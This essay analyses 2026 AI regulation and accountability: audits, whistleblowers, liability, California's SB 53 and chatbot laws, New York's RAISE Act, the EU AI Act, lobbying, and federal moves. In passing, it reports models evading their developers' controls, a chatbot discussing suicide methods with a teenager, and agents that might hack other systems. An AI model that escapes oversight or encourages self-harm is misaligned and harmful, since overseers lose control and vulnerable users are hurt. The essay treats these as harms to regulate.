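When Leo XIV presented his encyclical at the Vatican on 25 May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah said that every frontier company, including his own, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing". One he mentioned was the pressure to stay commercially viable. He called for outside criticism as a remedy. IBTimes UK's *Pope Leo XIV Tells Tech Giants to 'Disarm' AI* (2026) quotes him asking for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing" and "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend".

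It was a frank admission from a man with more than $20 billion at stake. But the companies hold most of the information critics need, and critics cannot force a company to do anything. Four remedies would give critics, or the people they speak for, more information or more power over the companies.

Independent audits have the best evidence behind them. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, and Microsoft's was wrong about 21 percent of darker-skinned women. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later that year for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Microsoft's error rate for the same group had fallen to about 1.5 percent. Amazon's program, which the first audit had not tested, was wrong about 31 percent of them. Publicly naming the companies seems to have worked. But the researchers could run the audit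 without permission because they needed only photographs, and nobody can find out a labeller's pay that way.

Where auditors do need access, it matters who pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment on industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that had to hire pollution auditors. Some plants kept choosing and paying their own. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited then polluted less. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, but those evaluators will be studying models. The companies' turbines and contractors also need to be audited, and someone other than the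 companies should choose the auditors.

Whistleblowers can reveal problems that auditors don't think to ask about. Anthropic's safety policy now includes a channel for reporting violations and a promise not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. There is little evidence yet on how well such promises work at AI companies. Money helps in other industries. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) that employees exposed 41 percent of large frauds in American health care, where they can often claim a share of what the government recovers, and 14 percent elsewhere. Anthropic's promise to its own staff might not help a contractor's employee in Nairobi.

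Labellers and neighbours have hardly any say in how AI companies are run. Anthropic's employees get votes for pledging shares to charity, but they are its best-paid workers, and its contractors' workers get no votes. German law puts employees on the boards of large companies, and *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), a review of the research by Simon Jäger, Shakked Noy and Benjamin Schoefer, found that such arrangements had small positive effects or none. One or two seats for labellers or neighbours might therefore change little, since other directors could outvote them. A contract might protect the neighbours better. If xAI had signed one with the residents of Southaven, promising to fit filters by a certain date, they could have sued if it missed the date, without having to prove that anybody was ill.

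Liability is the only remedy so far that has made a company pay large sums to people it wronged. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement pays for books it pirated, and OpenAI introduced parental controls after the Raines sued. It is less clear whether such payments deter anyone. In Mint's *Anthropic faces cost of AI training data piracy*, the lawyer Tod Cohen said the settlement looked like a win for Anthropic, which had to delete the pirated files but not dismantle its models.

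Courts also handle some injuries better than others. Authors whose books were pirated could point to their titles on a list of the files, and they did not need to prove how much money they had lost because copyright law sets damages for each work. A family suing over a suicide has to show that a chatbot contributed to it, and a labeller with nightmares may find no court that will hear a claim against a company in San Francisco. People living near xAI's turbines could more easily prove that the turbines made them ill if monitors on their street had measured the air before and after the turbines started.

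## Do laws aimed at future catastrophes leave present harms uncovered?

California and New York have each passed a law aimed at catastrophes that applies to the companies building the most powerful AI models. These laws offer almost nothing to the parents of a teenager who dies after months of talking to a chatbot. Those parents have to rely on other laws, some much older than AI and one signed only in September 2026.

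### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaping the control of its developer or user; or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

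SB 53's list of model actions excludes as much harm as its numerical thresholds do. If a data centre's gas turbines gave 500 people asthma, the law would not apply, because no model would have done anything on the list.

Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to have all these duties.

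New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. It does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the amendments brought it close to California's law. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's definition of catastrophic risk but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new state office, funded by developers, will oversee the law, but individuals cannot sue under it.

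### Laws that protect one person at a time

Laws on the harms AI already does usually have no minimum number of victims. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and, from July 2027, must report on it to the state every year, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243*. Anyone injured because an operator broke the law can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). New York has a similar law, but it gives injured people no right to sue, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*.

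On 10 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a stricter chatbot law for children, SB 1119, which lawmakers called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* sets out its main duties. Operators must assess the risks to children before they release a chatbot and have a crisis plan for suicidal users. By default, a child can use the chatbot for at most one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits. The law also requires independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. California laws signed in September normally take effect the following January, so Adam's Law is probably not in force yet.

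Separate laws cover deepfakes and discrimination. Since May 2026, the federal Take It Down Act has required online platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have stated that the state's ban on discrimination covers employers who screen applicants with automated systems. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of some hiring software. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the RAISE Act as an exception because most state AI laws and proposals deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception.

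The European Union's AI Act covers present harms and catastrophes in one law. It bans some practices, such as exploiting a child's vulnerability in a way likely to cause significant harm. It also regulates "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, and sets extra rules for general models that pose a "systemic risk", which includes serious effects on fundamental rights as well as on public safety. By default, a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Regulators can also consider how many people use the model, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis *SB 53* (2025).

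The bans have applied since February 2025 and the rules for general models since August 2025. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. On that timetable, an applicant rejected by biased software would get the Act's protection more than two years after the rules for general models began. The Commission blamed the delay on late technical standards, not competing work on catastrophes, though it looks like the neglect that critics complain of.

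### One death under each law

Suppose a 16-year-old in Sacramento talks to a general-purpose chatbot every night for months. The chatbot discusses ways to die and never refers him to a crisis line, and he kills himself. The company that built it far exceeds SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue.

His death alone falls below SB 53's threshold of 51, and encouraging suicide is not on the law's list of dangerous acts. The law also counts only deaths from a single incident, so if the same chatbot contributed to 200 suicides in 200 separate conversations, SB 53 would probably still not treat them as a catastrophe.

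The family's lawyers could also argue that the death was a critical safety incident, which under SB 53 includes "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", with no minimum number of victims. SB 53 does not define loss of control, so they could argue that a model that ignored its safety training was out of control. The company would answer that the model was running normally on the company's servers, and it would probably win. Even if the company had to report the death, the family could not get the report through a public-records request.

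The main dispute under SB 243 would be whether a general-purpose chatbot counts as a companion chatbot. The definition seems to fit one that a boy confided in every night. But a company could cite the California Legislature's *SB 243*, an analysis written for lawmakers, which contrasted companion chatbots with "general-use models such as ChatGPT". OpenAI would find it awkward to make the same argument under Adam's Law, which uses the same definition. Lawmakers named that law after a ChatGPT user, and OpenAI publicly supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

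If Adam's Law had been in force, the company would have needed a crisis plan that included referrals, and in some cases would have had to warn his parents. Most of these protections would not have applied if he had been 30. If he had lived in the EU, its definition of a serious incident would have covered his death, because it includes the death of one person if an AI system led to it directly or indirectly. The maker of a model with systemic risk must report such incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

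| Law | In force, December 2026 | What it requires in this case |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Probably nothing |
| RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Probably nothing |
| SB 243 | Yes | A procedure for suicidal users, if the chatbot counts as a companion |
| Adam's Law | Probably from January 2027 | Risk assessment, crisis plan, time limits, audits |
| Deepfake and hiring laws | Mostly | Nothing |
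| EU AI Act (if he lived in the EU) | Partly | A report to the AI Office, if the model led to the death |

The parents could also sue for negligence or over a defective product, as Adam Raine's parents did. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both state that their duties add to those under other laws and do not take away any existing remedy. So the company could not end a negligence suit by showing that it had obeyed SB 53.

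### Did the catastrophe laws crowd out other laws?

In 2025, lawmakers weakened both their rules on catastrophe and their rules on chatbots. If catastrophe laws had displaced other protection, one would instead expect lawmakers to have passed strong rules on catastrophe and weak or no rules on chatbots.

| Bill | Earlier version | As passed or amended |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yearly outside audits from 2030; penalties up to $10 million | No audits; penalties up to $1 million |
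| RAISE Act | Penalties up to $10 million, then $30 million | Penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 243 | Regular outside audits; reports on how often users expressed suicidal thoughts | No audits; reports on how often operators referred users to crisis services |

Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counts more than a dozen AI laws that California enacted in the same autumn as SB 53. Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept companies from offering chatbots to minors unless they could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations. But he did so hours after signing a law on companion chatbots, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*, and there is no sign that the veto was a trade for SB 53. A year later, Adam's Law restored outside audits for chatbots that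 children use. SB 53 still does not require outside audits, so on this point California now regulates children's chatbots more strictly than catastrophic risks.

Groups that work on present harms also supported SB 53 rather than treating it as a rival to their work. The Assembly committee's list of supporters includes California's labour federation, Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and Oakland Privacy, along with the Future of Life Institute and the AI Futures Project. But supporting a bill takes a union little effort, so the list is weaker evidence than the laws themselves.

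Critics can make a better case from the committee's own analysis. The committee lists deepfakes, bias, privacy violations, environmental damage and lost jobs among the risks that have "already had real-world impacts", and describes loss of control and mass harm by malicious actors as less established. SB 53 deals almost entirely with the less established risks. Other American laws cover some of what it leaves out, but unevenly. Children have gained the most from these laws, and data labelers in Nairobi have gained nothing.

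### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Reporting rules could serve people worried about present harms as well as those worried about future catastrophes. A company that must investigate incidents needs staff who read complaints, keep records and can get a manager's attention, and the same staff could handle a report about a suicidal user. Newsom convened an expert group after he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on catastrophic risk. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as near-term priorities.

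The experts cited tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about lung cancer. The comparison is a good argument for disclosure, but it also shows what is wrong with SB 53's definitions. A tobacco law with the same threshold would not have covered lung cancer, because smokers die one at a time.

The whistleblower rules are just as narrow. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a danger of catastrophe or a violation of SB 53. An earlier draft also covered contractors, but lawmakers removed them. California's general law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations, so it would protect an engineer who reported a violation of Adam's Law. But neither law would clearly protect her if she reported that a lawful product seemed to be driving adults to suicide. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower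 section.

Lawmakers could make incident reports cover present harms as well as future catastrophes by requiring companies to report any death to which a model contributed, as the EU does. Companies would then have to decide which of many deaths to investigate, and would often be unsure of the cause. But they would also have evidence about a harm that SB 53 now lets them omit from their reports.

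SB 53 also doesn't require audits to check what companies submit. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, points out that the state will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

### Who paid for the lobbying?

In November 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of the technology. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks was relying on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that want advanced AI strictly regulated or halted. She traces much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, and puts the total at more than $1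 billion.

Weiss-Blatt's research is good evidence that a few rich people pay for much of the work on AI risk, but weaker evidence that they manufactured public opinion, because the $1 billion includes money for studying the danger and groups can share a funder without coordinating. Sacks pointed out that 83 percent of people polled in China thought AI did more good than harm, against 39 percent in the United States. But the same survey found 40 percent in Canada and 36 percent in the Netherlands, and Sacks would need to explain why those figures are so close to the American one if the donors' campaign was in the United States.

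Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a blog about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not extinction. He is not a neutral source, but if he is right, the donors have been funding work on a risk that most people don't worry about.

The Bull Moose Project, a group that supports Trump's "America First" politics, gives a much larger figure of $5.9 billion over six years. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), this figure includes spending on left-of-centre political causes and general grantmaking, so it does not measure lobbying on AI.

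The Examiner also describes a harder case, Humans First, which calls itself a movement of grassroots conservatives. It grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, whose early funding came from Moskovitz's organisation. In May 2026 more than 60 Trump loyalists signed the group's letter asking Trump to have powerful models examined and approved before release. Some of his other allies called the group "astroturf", a paid campaign posing as a popular one. Its leader, Amy Kremer, replied that it had taken no money from Moskovitz and had separated from the centre before she joined. She said she was moved by stories of chatbots manipulating children. The group's origins are a reason to ask who pays for it now, but they don't show that its supporters are insincere.

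The industry has also spent heavily on politics. In 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million that opposes strict state laws on AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

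Companies don't take the same side on every bill. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and supported Adam's Law in 2026. Elon Musk supported SB 1047, although it would have bound xAI. Anthropic supported SB 53, while trade groups such as TechNet opposed it unless lawmakers amended it.

Anthropic's support for SB 53 is the main evidence for regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to favour themselves. In a letter quoted by the Assembly committee, Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. Such a law can still burden rivals that don't follow those practices. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators at the expense of start-ups.

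The charge of burdening small companies doesn't fit SB 53 well, because most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Lawmakers raised the threshold from $100 million, which exempted more small companies. Trade groups complained instead that SB 53 was too easy on small developers whose models might be dangerous.

The amendments to SB 53 are better evidence of influence. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty by 90 percent "to address opposition concerns". The opponents the committee lists are mostly business groups. If anyone captured the bill, it was mainly companies that wanted fewer rules, although the result was acceptable to Anthropic too.

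### Stricter rules or none

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions, used sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting. Critics on the left often make this point when asking for more rules, but Newsom used it to block one. He did not accuse anyone of sacrificing people alive today.

Attempts to override state law would remove both kinds of protection. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which could have blocked many chatbot rules as well as SB 53. That December, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the agencies would have to win in court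 or Congress would have to act. In the order, Trump also called for a national law that would spare state rules on child safety. If Congress passed such a law, Adam's Law might survive while SB 53 and protections for adults disappeared.

### Washington in 2026

The administration has become more cautious about catastrophic risks while attacking the people who warn of them. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes two directives from June. An executive order on 2 June let the National Security Agency decide which models are powerful enough to need review, and set up a way for companies to submit them voluntarily before release. A memorandum on 6 June required security agencies to test the AI they use and banned them from using it for unlawful surveillance of citizens. It also let the government drop suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policy. Klare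 connects the change partly to models that had evaded their developers' controls and to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with Dario Amodei, Brockman, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. InfoCity's *Дональд Трамп и главы IT-гигантов США подписали соглашение о контроле над ИИ* (2026) reports that they also promised an internal team to check the controls, which are meant to cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to stop models from hacking other systems.

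Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Business Today's *Trump’s AI push* points out that companies choose their own evaluators, need not publish the findings and face no penalty for breaking their promises. None of the accord's steps concerns suicidal users, power plants or contractors' pay. On the same day, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres despite local objections and promised that the companies would help the areas where they build, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

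The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has powers that the accord lacks. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. A subpoena demands evidence but does not establish that a company broke the law.

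The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices even when fewer than 51 people are harmed. If a company advertised a chatbot as safe for teenagers while its own tests showed otherwise, that could be deceptive. The FTC could use the same power against a company that misled customers about whether its agents might break into other computers, so an old law covers some present harms and some of the dangers that worry longtermists.

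Under federal law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A company may therefore cite benefits in its defence, but only those that come from the practice itself. For example, an AI company could not defend its lack of a crisis plan for suicidal teenagers by citing a future cure for cancer, because the cure would not come from leaving out the plan.

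The FTC may not be enough on its own. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on a White House task force that Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes as focused more on American industry's lead than on regulation. He has nonetheless suggested that developers should be liable if agents they instruct in security tests hack somebody. But the FTC's unfairness power protects consumers, and people who breathe a data centre's exhaust or label training data may never have used the AI product.
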